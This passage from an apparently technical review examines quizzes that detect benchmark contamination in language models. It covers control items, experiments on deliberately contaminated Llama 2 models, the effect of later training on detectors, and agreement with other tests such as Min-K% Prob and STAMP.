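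Rosenblat and colleagues therefore compared each model's scores on older and later books. For paywalled text, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.82, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.96. GPT-4o mini reached 0.56 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.54, both close to chance. When they shuffled the labels marking books as older or later, only 1.4 per cent of 5,000 shuffles gave an AUC as high as GPT-4o's. They call the finding preliminary, mainly because they tested so few books.

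A quirk of Claude's writing is unlikely to explain the gap between older and later books. On a smaller sample of paragraphs, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.74 with Claude's paraphrases, 0.85 with Gemma's and 0.81 with Qwen's.

### Why strong clues hide memory

A high control rate makes memory harder to measure as well. To estimate the share *m* of the benchmark's items that a model has memorised, a tester can use the DCQ's formula for the minimum, with the control rate *c* in place of the position baseline and the recognition rate *r* on the benchmark:

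*m* = (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

If a model finds 78 per cent of the control items and 90 per cent of the benchmark items, the gap is only 12 points, but the formula gives a memorised share of about 55 per cent.

With 100 questions in each quiz, that estimate has a margin of error of about 32 percentage points either way. If the control rate were 25 per cent and the model had memorised the same share of the benchmark, it would pick the original for about 66 per cent of the benchmark's items, and the margin would fall to about 13 points.

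Rosenblat and colleagues expect the difference could become undetectable for single paragraphs once the control rate exceeds 96 per cent. With 24 orders per paragraph, that rate means fewer than one mistake per paragraph on average, so memory can barely improve the score. Using harder decoys that give fewer clues would help more than adding questions.

### When controls differ from the benchmark

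Control items work only if the clue is about as strong in them as in the benchmark. Texts from a later period may differ in topic or style, and that difference could look like memory in the quiz results. For example, some recent writers may have polished their prose with a chatbot. Their sentences would look more like the paraphrases, so the model would pick them out less often, and older books would seem memorised by comparison.

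Rosenblat and colleagues argue that such drift should matter less in this kind of quiz, because each passage competes only with paraphrases that have the same names, dates and ideas. They also tested for drift by repeating the analysis with false, earlier cutoff dates for GPT-4o's training data. If writing had changed steadily over time, these dates should have separated the books about as well as the true one. For single paragraphs, the false dates gave AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.635 for the true date, although the interval for the true date was wide (0.504 to 0.750).

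Some false dates after the true one gave higher scores than the true date. This led the researchers to the two control books that had been on sale as drafts before publication. The publisher had released an early version of *Building Green Software* in July 2023, eight months before its official publication and three months before GPT-4o's training data ended. Leaving this book out raised the AUC for all text from 0.79 to 0.86. A contaminated control makes the comparison understate memorisation, because memory then raises the scores of both groups. Testers therefore need the date when a text first became available, which may be earlier than its publication date.

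The O'Reilly books also show how a difference in style can mislead. GPT-4o's AUC was 0.82 for paywalled text but 0.64 for the free previews. This gap may reflect style rather than heavier reliance by OpenAI on the paywalled text, since the previews consist largely of chapter openings, with phrases such as "in this chapter". When Rosenblat and colleagues compared passages just before and just after the paywall, the AUC was 0.80 for the free passages and 0.74 for the paywalled ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They do not attribute the original gap to the paywall.

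The instruction in a benchmark quiz usually names the dataset. If the tester keeps that name for control items, the instruction is false, and a model that knows the benchmark well may answer "none". This would lower the control rate and exaggerate the difference. A forced choice, which removes the "none" option, prevents this. Leaving out the name avoids the false statement but may weaken the cue to memory, a concern that Pokrywka and colleagues raise about their own little-known dataset. Giving the controls another name could also affect how the model answers.

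A tester can allow for imperfect controls when reporting the result. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, do this for a test that compares a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on rewritten versions. They treat the observed gap as the sum of an exposure effect and the gap that rewriting would produce without exposure. They estimate the second part from private control questions, assume that this estimate is within *ρ* of the benchmark's true value, and show how the conclusion changes as *ρ* grows.

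The same reasoning applies to a wording quiz. The interval for Jev-1.14's gap was about −2 to 17 points. If the clue could be up to five points stronger or weaker in the control items than in the published ones, the interval widens to about −7 to 22.

A tester cannot determine the right value of *ρ* from the data and should not assume that it is small. Opoku and Banahene cite an earlier study in which rewording alone produced an accuracy gap of about 21 points in uncontaminated base models on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. That figure measures accuracy, so it does not carry over to recognition rates, but it shows how large an effect rewording can have without any exposure. The best protection is to make the controls as similar to the benchmark as possible, for example by asking the benchmark's writers for new items and keeping them private.

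## Tests on models with known contamination

Control items show how a model answers when it has no memory of the texts. The opposite test is to train a model on chosen items and check whether the quiz detects them. Two studies have done this. Golchin and Surdeanu found that the DCQ detected most of the items they had added, while Samuel and colleagues found that WPQ results barely changed. Both used the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, so a difference between models cannot explain the conflict.

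### Adding 1,000 items to a model

Golchin and Surdeanu used two datasets from 2023 that were too recent for GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 to have seen. MeetingBank contains summaries of meetings. AuTexTification contains human-written and machine-written texts, used to test programs that tell the two apart.

They trained each model on 1,000 items from each dataset separately, making three passes (epochs) through the items. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 and low-rank adaptation for Llama 2, a method that reduces the computing resources needed by freezing the model's parameters and training a small set of new ones. The items were plain records without instructions, to imitate how benchmark items appear in pre-training data.

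Each trained model then took the DCQ on three samples of 100 items. In one sample the model had seen every item, in another it had seen half, and in the third it had seen none. These are the DCQ's maximum rates:

| Model and dataset | All seen | Half seen | None seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 87% | 49% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 70% | 48% | 5% |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 85% | 48% | 2% |
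| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 74% | 47% | 2% |

The completion test missed nearly all of this contamination. It detected one item in 100 in three of the four fully seen samples, and none in the fourth or in any half-seen sample. A tester who relied on it could have concluded that a model was uncontaminated when it had been trained on every item three times.

The gap between the first and last columns is the best evidence that the quiz responds to training. In Llama 2, the effect was strong enough to overcome a preference for certain answer positions. In a decoy-only quiz on MeetingBank, Llama 2 chose A or C for 98 of 100 questions and never answered "none of these". The DCQ therefore put the originals at B or D, and the model still picked the original for 85 of the 100 items it had seen. Its 2 per cent on unseen items is weaker evidence, because its preference for A and C would by itself keep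 the score near zero.

The DCQ's minimum, which subtracts picks due to position, was zero for all four unseen samples. Neither GPT-3.5 nor Llama 2 picked an original more often than it had picked a decoy in the same position. If fluency or some other clue had revealed the originals, we would expect at least a small excess, so the result suggests that these two models weren't using such clues. However, a strong bias towards A or C could hide the effect of a faint clue, and newer models may be better at detecting one.

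The conditions were also close to ideal for the quiz, because the models were trained on the items three times, at the very end of training, in much the same format as the quiz options.

### Errors that cancel out

The quiz seemed to do best on the half-seen samples, where it reported 47 to 49 per cent and the true figure was 50. The paper also gives recall and precision, which readers can use to calculate how many mistakes each total contains. Recall is the share of seen items whose originals the model picked. Precision is the share of picked originals that the model had seen.

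For GPT-3.5 on MeetingBank, recall was 88 per cent, which is 44 of the 50 seen items. The model picked 49 originals in all, so the other five came from the 50 items it had not seen. As a check, 44 divided by 49 is 89.8 per cent, the precision in the paper. The same steps give whole numbers for the other three settings:

| Model and dataset | Seen items found | Seen items missed | Unseen items wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
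|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 44 | 6 | 5 (10%) | 49 |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 35 | 15 | 13 (26%) | 48 |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 42 | 8 | 6 (12%) | 48 |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 37 | 13 | 10 (20%) | 47 |

Golchin and Surdeanu do not report these counts, which are calculated from the published table. The totals come close to 50 partly because false alarms offset misses. GPT-3.5 missed 15 of the AuTexTification items it had seen and wrongly flagged 13 others, so its total was two short of 50.

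How well the errors cancel depends on how much of the sample the model has seen. Let *s* be the share of items seen, *h* the share of those that the quiz finds, and *f* the share of unseen items that it wrongly flags. The expected recognition rate is then

*sh* + (1 − *s*)*f*

This equals the true share only when *s* = *f* / (1 − *h* + *f*). With the figures in the table, that happens when the model has seen between 43 and 46 per cent of the items, depending on the setting. Testing the quiz on a sample where the model has seen half the items therefore makes it look nearly as accurate as possible.

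At lower levels of contamination, most flagged items would be false alarms. If GPT-3.5 had seen only 10 of 100 AuTexTification items, and the quiz caught seen items and wrongly flagged unseen ones at the same rates as before, it would report contamination of about 30 per cent. GPT-3.5 would have seen only seven of those 30 or so items. This matters because the DCQ paper presents the quiz as a way to identify which items leaked, as well as to estimate how many.

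False alarms were also much more common in the half-seen samples than in the wholly unseen ones. Across the four settings, the models flagged 34 of 200 unseen items (17 per cent) in the half-seen samples and 12 of 400 (3 per cent) in the wholly unseen samples, although the trained models and source datasets were the same. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference in any setting except GPT-3.5 on MeetingBank.

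Position habits cannot account for the discrepancy either. The published ranges imply that the models picked between four and six decoys per 100 questions at the relevant positions. Even if all those picks had fallen on unseen items, they would explain at most 20 of the 34 false alarms. Perhaps these items happened to have worse decoys or to resemble the training items more closely. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy. If the lower false-alarm rates are correct, the half-seen totals should have been between about 38 and 46 per cent.

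The same table also has odd precision figures. When a model has seen every item, there are no unseen items to flag, so precision should be 100 per cent. The paper instead prints 87, 70, 85 and 74 per cent, the same as the recall figures. Dividing by all 100 questions instead of the number of originals picked would give these numbers. The precision figures for models that had seen half the items fit the usual definition exactly in all four settings, so the false-alarm counts are probably right. Readers could check those counts item by item in the published data.

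### The Llama 2 oracle

Samuel and colleagues wanted to know whether detection methods work on contamination from instruction fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on questions paired with good answers. They deliberately contaminated Llama 2 and called the resulting model an oracle, because they knew the result a correct test should give.

The training data came from six benchmarks. The researchers kept each question but replaced the published answer with a chain-of-thought solution (an answer that sets out its reasoning) written by Llama 2 itself. They joined the items in groups of four, in their original order, and trained all of the model's parameters for three epochs. They used all of some partitions, a half or a quarter of others, and none of the remaining three.

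This table gives the WPQ's recognition rates before and after that training:

| Partition | Share in training | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, test | 100% | 29% | 33% | +4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 100% | 33% | 38% | +5 |
| ARC-Challenge, training | 50% | 27% | 29% | +2 |
| DROP, training | 50% | 29% | 29% | 0 |
| HumanEval, test | 25% | 75% | 76% | +1 |
| GSM8K, training | 25% | 60% | 37% | −23 |
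| ARC-Challenge, test | 0% | 25% | 31% | +6 |
| DROP, test | 0% | 38% | 33% | −5 |
| GSM8K, test | 0% | 62% | 57% | −5 |

The largest rise was on a partition that Samuel and colleagues had left out. If each quiz had 100 questions, as in the study's main results, the 95 per cent margin of error on each change is about 12 to 14 points. The only change larger than its margin was a fall on GSM8K's training partition, where contamination should have produced a rise.

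The margin would be smaller if the model answered the same questions both times, because one could then count how many answers changed. Even so, the rises on the two fully included benchmarks could still be due to chance. In the most favourable case for BIG-Bench Hard, five answers changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, which would happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The four-point rise on MMLU is even weaker evidence. Changing only the dataset name made a larger difference on average in the quizzes of Uppadhyay and colleagues.

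A change within the margin of error could mean that the quiz failed or that it was too small to show anything. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) says that studies often fail to distinguish tests that make an unsound comparison from tests that have too little data to detect the effect. Here, sample size can explain only some of the results.

HumanEval and GSM8K's training partition were poor tests because the model already picked most of the originals and only a quarter of the items went into training. If it had memorised that quarter perfectly and answered the rest as before, its rates would have risen by six and ten points respectively, to about 81 and 70 per cent. Rises of that size would be hard to detect with 100 questions.

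MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard were much fairer tests, because every item was in the training data and the starting rates were low. In the DCQ experiment, Llama 2 recognised 74 to 85 per cent of the fully seen items. If the WPQ had worked as well, both rates would have risen by more than 35 points, but the margins of error rule out a rise of more than about 18. For the ARC-Challenge and DROP training partitions, half of which went into training, the rates should have passed 50 per cent but stayed at 29. Using more questions would have made these figures more precise without changing the conclusion.

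The 23-point fall on GSM8K needs a separate explanation, which the paper does not offer. Forgetting seems unlikely, since the model had just trained on some of these problems. The rate for the test partition also fell, and the difference between the two falls is within sampling error, so the cause may have affected both partitions equally. For example, a model just trained on worked solutions might start solving the maths problem instead of naming an option. This is possible because the WPQ lets a model write before it answers, but checking would require reading the replies.

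It is also unclear how much wording the oracle had memorised. The completion test found no exact or near-exact copies in any partition after training. Min-K% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of the least likely words, fell for all nine partitions. Samuel and colleagues found this surprising because training should make a text more probable. However, they print the averages as positive numbers, and a log-probability is never positive. If they dropped the minus signs, the lower values mean the texts did become more probable. The values for the three excluded partitions fell nearly as much as most of the others, so the model may have learned more about the general style of these benchmarks than about particular items.

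### Why the two experiments may disagree

The two experiments differed in almost everything except the model and the number of epochs:

| | DCQ experiment | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Plain records | Questions with new worked answers |
| Amount | 1,000 items from one dataset | Parts of six benchmarks at once |
| What the training adjusted in Llama 2 | A small set of added parameters | All parameters |
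| Who wrote the decoys | GPT-4 | LLaMA-3-70b-chat |
| Place of the original | Rarely chosen positions, best result reported | Random |

Nobody has changed these one at a time, so every explanation below is untested.

The training text seems the most likely cause. Golchin and Surdeanu trained the models to predict the items themselves, word by word. In instruction fine-tuning, developers often give the model the question as input and train it to predict only the answer. If Samuel and colleagues did this, the training would have done little to teach the oracle the wording of the questions, which is all the WPQ tests. They do not say which words the oracle was trained to predict. Even if these included the questions, the long new answers would have made up much of the text.

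This explanation would limit what the quiz can detect but would not invalidate it. A model that learned how to solve a benchmark's questions but not their exact wording has no verbatim memory to detect, though its benchmark score could still be too high.

Format may also matter. The training records in the DCQ experiment probably looked much like the quiz options, while the oracle was trained on questions in groups of four with worked solutions. The WPQ's quizzes on MMLU and ARC-Challenge also left out the answer choices, which the model may have memorised along with the questions.

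The amount of training text could also explain the difference. MMLU's test partition alone has about 14,000 questions, and the model was trained on those alongside five other benchmarks. Three passes through only 1,000 records may leave a stronger trace of each one. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, might contribute too. Samuel and colleagues report theirs, but it is hard to compare fairly with the DCQ experiment because the two kinds of training respond differently to the same rate.

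The WPQ's decoys could also have been too close to the originals for the quiz to detect real memorisation, which is impossible to rule out without knowing their perturbation distances. Decoys with obvious faults are a less convincing explanation for the MMLU result, because they would have raised both scores, and the first was only 29 per cent.

Abstention may also have affected the results, although both quizzes offer "none of these". Llama 2 never chose that option in the decoy-only quizzes on MeetingBank and AuTexTification. Before the oracle training, its WPQ rates on ARC-Challenge were 25 and 27 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing among four texts without abstaining. If the fine-tuned model abstained more, that could have hidden a modest improvement.

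A fairly small experiment could narrow down the cause. A researcher would train two copies of one model on the same 1,000 questions, one with plain records and the other with worked answers, and give both copies both quizzes. If only the copy trained on plain records identified the originals, the training text would be the cause. If the DCQ detected the items in both copies and the WPQ in neither, the problem would be the WPQ.

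### What later training does to the evidence

In both experiments, the quiz came directly after the contamination. Developers usually continue training, often with reinforcement learning if the model is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer.

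In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ordinary chat models on half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model, and then applied reinforcement learning. They tried ten detectors before and after the reinforcement learning. Several could tell the seen questions from the unseen ones before it, but most of these became much weaker afterwards, even when the reinforcement learning used only clean problems. More reinforcement learning steps weakened them further.

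One contaminated model still scored about seven points higher on average than a version fine-tuned on clean data, so the models had not simply forgotten the benchmarks. More fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination, so the effect seems specific to reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues traced it to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can move the model. When they removed the clipping, the detector they examined kept nearly all its accuracy.

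The word perturbation quiz was not among the ten detectors. Most of those measured the probabilities or variety of a model's answers, whereas the quiz tests the model's memory of the question's wording. Reinforcement learning might not affect that memory, or it might change how the model handles multiple-choice questions and make the quiz unreliable in another way.

The same study has a result that resembles the oracle's. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked answers, as a last training step, accuracy usually rose but almost every detector performed close to chance. The contaminated models had also become more confident about similar unseen questions. The same kind of data did leave detectable traces in ordinary chat models, though.

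Later training also seems to weaken recall. *How Much Is Left Matters* cites an earlier finding that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could exactly complete 54.6 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, after seeing the first 60 per cent of each. DeepSeek fine-tuned this model on a stronger model's answers, and the resulting model completed 2.6 per cent. No one appears to have tried the quiz on this pair of models, which would be a good case for it because Orhan's experiment with GPT-J suggests that a model can still recognise text it can no longer recall.

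There is also evidence that traces of pre-training can survive. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, tested a detector that, like the quiz, needs only a model's output. The model predicts the next word of a passage twice, once from the passage alone and once with other passages from the same dataset placed before it. The extra passages tend to improve predictions of unfamiliar text and disrupt predictions of memorised text.

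Lau and colleagues tested the quiz on five open models with known training data, before and after instruction fine-tuning. Two of the models also had versions with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that people rate more highly. The AUC for separating seen from unseen datasets stayed the same or rose for four models and fell from 0.910 to 0.859 for the fifth, OLMo 7B. The unseen datasets were newer than the seen ones, so a change in style or topic may have contributed to the high AUCs.

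This does not contradict the findings of Wang and colleagues, who planted the benchmark questions during fine-tuning and then applied reinforcement learning. Lau and colleagues looked for whole datasets from pre-training, in models that had no reinforcement learning of that kind. They argue that multiple-choice formats distort a model's natural output and obscure what it has memorised, but they did not compare their method with a wording quiz.

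### Open models with planted test sets

A better test of the quiz would use models whose pre-training data contained benchmark items a known number of times. Wei, Godbole and colleagues built such models for *Hubble* (2025). Apparently no one has published results from a word perturbation quiz on them, but other tests on the same models suggest what difficulties to expect.

The main set has eight models, with one or eight billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion tokens of training text. Four are standard models, and the other four had the same training with extra texts inserted, including book passages, invented biographies and test items from benchmarks such as MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA. The researchers randomly chose whether to insert each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed any copies of these texts they found in the ordinary training data.

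The items with zero copies would make good controls for a quiz. They come from the same benchmark as the inserted items and were left out at random, so any clue in the wording should be equally strong in both groups. A tester could also measure how many copies it takes to raise the recognition rate.

The test in *Hubble* closest to a quiz uses pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording. Wei and colleagues inserted one randomly chosen sentence from each pair into the training text, then checked whether the model gave it a higher probability than the other. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy rose with the number of copies inserted, but more slowly in models trained on more text.

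This design avoids the fluency problem because each version was equally likely to be the one in the training data, so a bias towards natural writing would not help a model identify the version it was trained on. The same design would work with synonym swaps if a researcher trained a model on the original of some items and on a decoy of others.

Other results from *Hubble* suggest that a single exposure is very hard to detect. Wei and colleagues tried to separate inserted passages of little-read books from passages that they had left out, using the larger model with 500 billion tokens of training. A simple test based on how well the model predicted each passage gave these results:

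| Copies in the training data | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (0.5 is chance) | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |

The test was close to useless for passages that appeared once or four times, and nearly perfect for those that appeared at least 64 times. A quiz combines 100 items, so it might detect an effect too weak to see in a single item. But it records only the letter the model chooses, which carries less information than the probabilities this test used.

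Even so, a single copy can distort a benchmark. For models trained on 100 billion tokens, *Hubble* reports higher accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and the trivia benchmark PopQA for items that appeared just once in the training data. The AUC figures come from a different model and different texts, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, they raise the possibility that contamination can improve a score before a test can detect it.

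The timing of exposure also affects memorisation. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Inserting the same texts only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them out. In the DCQ experiment, the items came at the very end of training, so the result of 70 to 87 per cent is weak evidence about benchmarks that a model saw early on.

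*Hubble* also supports the idea that format matters. Wei and colleagues inserted some questions from WinoGrande, a benchmark of ambiguous sentences, into the training data as multiple-choice questions, then tested models on them as fill-in-the-blank sentences. Accuracy could fall as the number of inserted copies rose. The experiment tested whether models could answer the questions rather than recognise their wording, but it shows that a model may fail to use what it has memorised when a test presents the item differently.

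The quiz would need some adaptation for these models. They are small and have had no instruction training, so they may not follow the request to name a letter. A researcher could first fine-tune them lightly on unrelated quizzes, or directly compare the probabilities they assign to the four texts. Comparing probabilities would test the decoys but not the question-and-answer procedure that makes the quiz usable on closed models.

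Success on planted data would not show how well the quiz works elsewhere. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three other detectors on 25 models in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. One detector compares a suspect dataset with a similar one the model has not seen. It was right in 28 of 32 cases when both datasets came from the same source, but it gave false alarms when they differed in style or content. A quiz with poorly matched control items might give false alarms for the same reason.

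*Excess Separability* describes another set of open models, with 124 million and 1.4 billion parameters, whose developers planted benchmark items in the pre-training data. They included the medical benchmark PubMedQA once and CommonsenseQA twice. Every detector in the published comparison scored within a few points of chance on these models. The quiz was not part of that comparison either, so its detection limit for pre-training data remains unknown.

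## Results on public benchmarks and agreement with other tests

Although nobody knows how much pre-training exposure the quiz can detect, researchers have used it on many public benchmarks. Golchin and Surdeanu began with seven English datasets and three models from 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the models' highest recognition rates in the DCQ, and the share of items that GPT-4 reproduced exactly or almost exactly in the completion test:

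| Dataset | GPT-4, quiz | GPT-4, completion | GPT-3.5, quiz | Llama 2, quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 95% | 7% | 79% | 11% |
| AG News | 91% | 3% | 82% | 23% |
| IMDB | 82% | 0% | 55% | 14% |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 80% | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| SAMSum | 77% | 0% | 74% | 1% |
| RTE | 60% | 1% | 71% | 40% |
| WNLI | 51% | 15% | 13% | 23% |

GPT-4 recognised far more items than it could complete. Golchin and Surdeanu conclude that the quiz reveals contamination that the completion test misses, which fits their experiments with planted items. But the two tests rank the datasets differently. WNLI comes last in the quiz and first in the completion test, and the rank correlation across the seven datasets is about −0.04 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation). The rankings should be similar if both tests measured the same memory and the quiz were just more sensitive. Seven datasets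 are too few for a firm conclusion, and WNLI may be a special case because its short sentences leave a model few words to complete and the perturbing model few words to replace.

The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on Yelp is also hard to interpret. GPT-4 may have been trained on more of the reviews or retained more of their wording. It also wrote the decoys, which may have made them easier for it to reject.

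### OpenAI's own overlap figures

OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data directly and reported that about 25 per cent of HumanEval and 21 per cent of DROP overlapped with it. The DCQ's estimates of contamination in GPT-4 were higher, at 57 per cent for HumanEval and 44 per cent for DROP. Golchin and Surdeanu attribute the difference to contamination that the search missed.

OpenAI sampled at most 1,000 items per benchmark and searched the training data for three 50-character strings from each item. This search can miss a leaked item if the copy differs slightly in all three strings. It can also count an item that did not leak. For example, DROP's passages come from Wikipedia, so a string may match an encyclopaedia article even if the question and answer were never in the training data.

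The quiz measures how a model responds to wording. A model may have seen an item once and retained nothing, or awkward decoys may lead it to pick an original it has never seen. Recognition can therefore differ from the overlap between the training data and the benchmark, even if the tester measures both perfectly.

*How Much Is Left Matters* found a similar mismatch between overlap and recall. It searched the training data of the open model OLMo 2 for 15-word passages from MATH-500 and gave the completion test to that model's successor, Olmo 3. The test flagged 1 of the 28 problems whose passages appeared in a large collection of web text, but 16 of the 163 whose passages appeared in neither that collection nor OLMo 2's data. The comparison is rough because Olmo 3's developers had removed benchmark matches from part of its training data.

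False alarms at the rates seen in earlier tests cannot fully explain the gap between OpenAI's figures and the DCQ's. If OpenAI's figures were exactly right and GPT-4 recognised every leaked item, it would also have had to pick the original for about 42 per cent of the unseen HumanEval problems and 29 per cent of the unseen DROP items to reach its DCQ scores. In the half-seen samples with planted items, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 picked the original for 10 to 26 per cent of the unseen items. Either OpenAI's search missed many leaked items, or GPT-4 found more clues in the decoys than the other two models did.

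OpenAI included most of GSM8K's training partition in GPT-4's training data, so this is a case of known exposure. GPT-4 scored 79 per cent on that partition in the DCQ, as one would hope. Its WPQ scores were equal on the training and test partitions, which is less reassuring unless the test partition had leaked just as widely.

Samuel and colleagues also compared their results with OpenAI's figures and concluded that none of their methods had detected contamination in DROP. Yet in the WPQ, GPT-4 picked the original for 57 per cent of DROP's test items and 64 per cent of its training items. Samuel and colleagues evidently discounted these rates because they suspected the models were recognising the alterations. Golchin and Surdeanu, by contrast, treated 44 per cent on DROP as evidence of substantial contamination. Neither group had control items, so neither could show what GPT-4 would have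 scored on texts it had not seen.

### The same GPT-4 in two versions of the quiz

Both studies tested the same version of GPT-4. Its recognition rate was lower in the WPQ than in the DCQ on the AG News test partition (72 against 91 per cent) and the GSM8K training partition (72 against 79 per cent), but higher on HumanEval (83 against 57 per cent).

Sampling error could explain the difference on GSM8K, but the other two differences are more than three times their standard errors. Among the five partitions that both groups used, GPT-4 recognised HumanEval least often in the DCQ and most often in the WPQ. The DCQ reports the result for the best position, which should raise its scores and so cannot explain why HumanEval scored lower there.

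The recognition rate measures how a model responded to a particular set of decoys in a particular format, not how much of a benchmark the model has seen. GPT-4, for example, has rates of both 57 and 83 per cent on HumanEval. Two rates are comparable only if the tester built and scored both quizzes in the same way, and even then one set of decoys may contain more clues than the other.

### Results in many languages

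The October 2026 quizzes by Uppadhyay and colleagues covered seven models and 85 combinations of dataset and language. The models recognised an average of 32.6 per cent of PAWS-X, in which a model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 30.9 per cent of the mathematics problems in MGSM. Averages for the other six datasets ranged from 14.7 to 21.7 per cent.

Five of the datasets included English, and recognition was higher in English for all of them:

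| Dataset | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 47.6% | 30.1% |
| AfriMGSM | 45.7% | 15.3% |
| MGSM | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| MILU (knowledge questions for India) | 37.9% | 18.6% |
| Global MMLU | 26.1% | 16.6% |

Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that weaker decoys in languages with little training text could produce this gap even if English versions had not leaked more. The gap was widest for AfriMGSM, which includes the Amharic quiz with the smallest perturbation distance in the study. Weaker decoys could explain this, but the gap would also be wide if the models' training data contained few copies of the African translations.

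Release dates allow a rough check of the quiz. Llama-3.1-8B came out in July 2024, before four of the benchmarks, and its average recognition rates on those four were between 8.7 and 11.1 per cent. It recognised 17.9 per cent of MGSM, from 2022, and 33.2 per cent of PAWS-X, from 2019. We would expect lower rates on the newer benchmarks if the quiz responds to exposure, but those benchmarks also cover more languages in which the decoys may be weak.

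Gemma-3-12B's result is harder to explain. Google released the model in March 2025, and it recognised 36.0 per cent of IndicParam, a set of knowledge questions in Indian languages that came out eight months later. Position bias is an unlikely cause because the DCQ corrects for it. Either the questions were online before the benchmark appeared, or the decoys made the originals easy to identify.

### Agreement with probability, order and completion tests

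If several tests detect contamination, their results should be correlated. Samuel and colleagues compared the WPQ with the completion test and two tests that require a model's probabilities. Min-K% Prob examines a text's least likely words, and the canonical order test checks whether the model gives a dataset a higher probability in its published order than in other orders. They also devised a local order quiz, which shows the model one item and asks which of four others comes next in the dataset.

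These are the rank correlations between the WPQ's scores and the results of the other tests:

| Test | Correlation with the WPQ |
|---|---|
| Min-K% Prob | 0.32 |
| Canonical order test | 0.08 |
| Local order quiz | −0.01 |
| Completion test | −0.07 |

The correlation of 0.32 may indicate weak disagreement between the quiz and Min-K% Prob rather than weak agreement. Samuel and colleagues ran Min-K% Prob only on LLaMA models and may have printed its averages without their minus signs. Recalculating the correlation from the 31 pairs of values in their tables gives 0.34, so they probably used the numbers as printed. If the minus signs are missing, larger numbers mean less probable text, and the models recognised originals slightly more often in datasets that Min-K% Prob would rate as less familiar.

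Most of this correlation also comes from differences between models. It is only 0.03 within LLaMA 3, and within LLaMA 2 it is 0.06 before the deliberate contamination and 0.20 after. The WPQ and Min-K% Prob therefore barely agree on which datasets a given model has seen.

The other tests have weaknesses of their own, so this disagreement does not show that the quiz is wrong. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 papers on detection and cites two studies in which Min-K% Prob performed close to chance when the seen and unseen texts came from the same sources. Min-K% Prob's better results elsewhere may have come from differences in date or topic between the seen and unseen texts.

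The order test can detect a leak only if the model read many items together in their published order. The local order quiz has a different problem on IMDB, whose files often contain several reviews of one film in a row, so a model could find the next review by looking for one about the same film. LLaMA 3 picked the next review in IMDB's test partition 86 per cent of the time, which Samuel and colleagues regard as evidence of contamination, but it recognised only 41 per cent of the reviews from that partition in the WPQ.

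Fu and colleagues group the quiz with methods that assume verbatim memorisation, and note that exposure to a text does not always lead a model to memorise it word for word. They add that a model can pick the right option by chance, so these methods work better for whole datasets than for single items.

Comparing several models on the same items could help separate memorised answers from those reached by luck or from clues. *How Much Is Left Matters* did this for the completion test. It kept a warning about an item only if models from other families mostly failed to complete it. This cut the share of MATH-500 problems flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6 to 11.4 per cent, and the share flagged for models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family to under 2 per cent. A tester could apply the same rule to the quiz and discount originals that nearly every model picks, but this would also hide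 leaks that all the models share, which are likely for a famous benchmark.

### STAMP and the quiz

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) introduced STAMP, a test that the owner of a text prepares before publication. A language model writes several rewordings of the text, each with a different watermark. To add a watermark, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists at each step and nudges the model towards words from one of them. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private.

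If a model later assigns higher probability to the published version than to the private ones, it has probably been exposed to the published version. All the versions come from the same process, so a model without that exposure should not consistently assign higher probability to any one of them. Unlike the quiz, this test needs access to the model's probabilities.

Rastogi and colleagues planted four benchmarks in training data for Pythia 1B, a small open model. Each test item appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001 per cent of the data. STAMP detected all four with p-values below 0.001, while Min-K% Prob performed at chance.

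Uppadhyay and colleagues had to adapt the method, because their benchmarks were already public. They used Qwen-3.5 397B to write nine paraphrases of each item and compared them with the original. The table shows how often this test flagged a combination of model and language, beside the average recognition rate in the DCQ:

| Dataset | STAMP, combinations flagged | DCQ, recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
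| PAWS-X | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| IndicParam | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| MMMLU | 2.0% | 19.6% |
| Global MMLU | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| INCLUDE | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| MILU | 0.0% | 21.7% |

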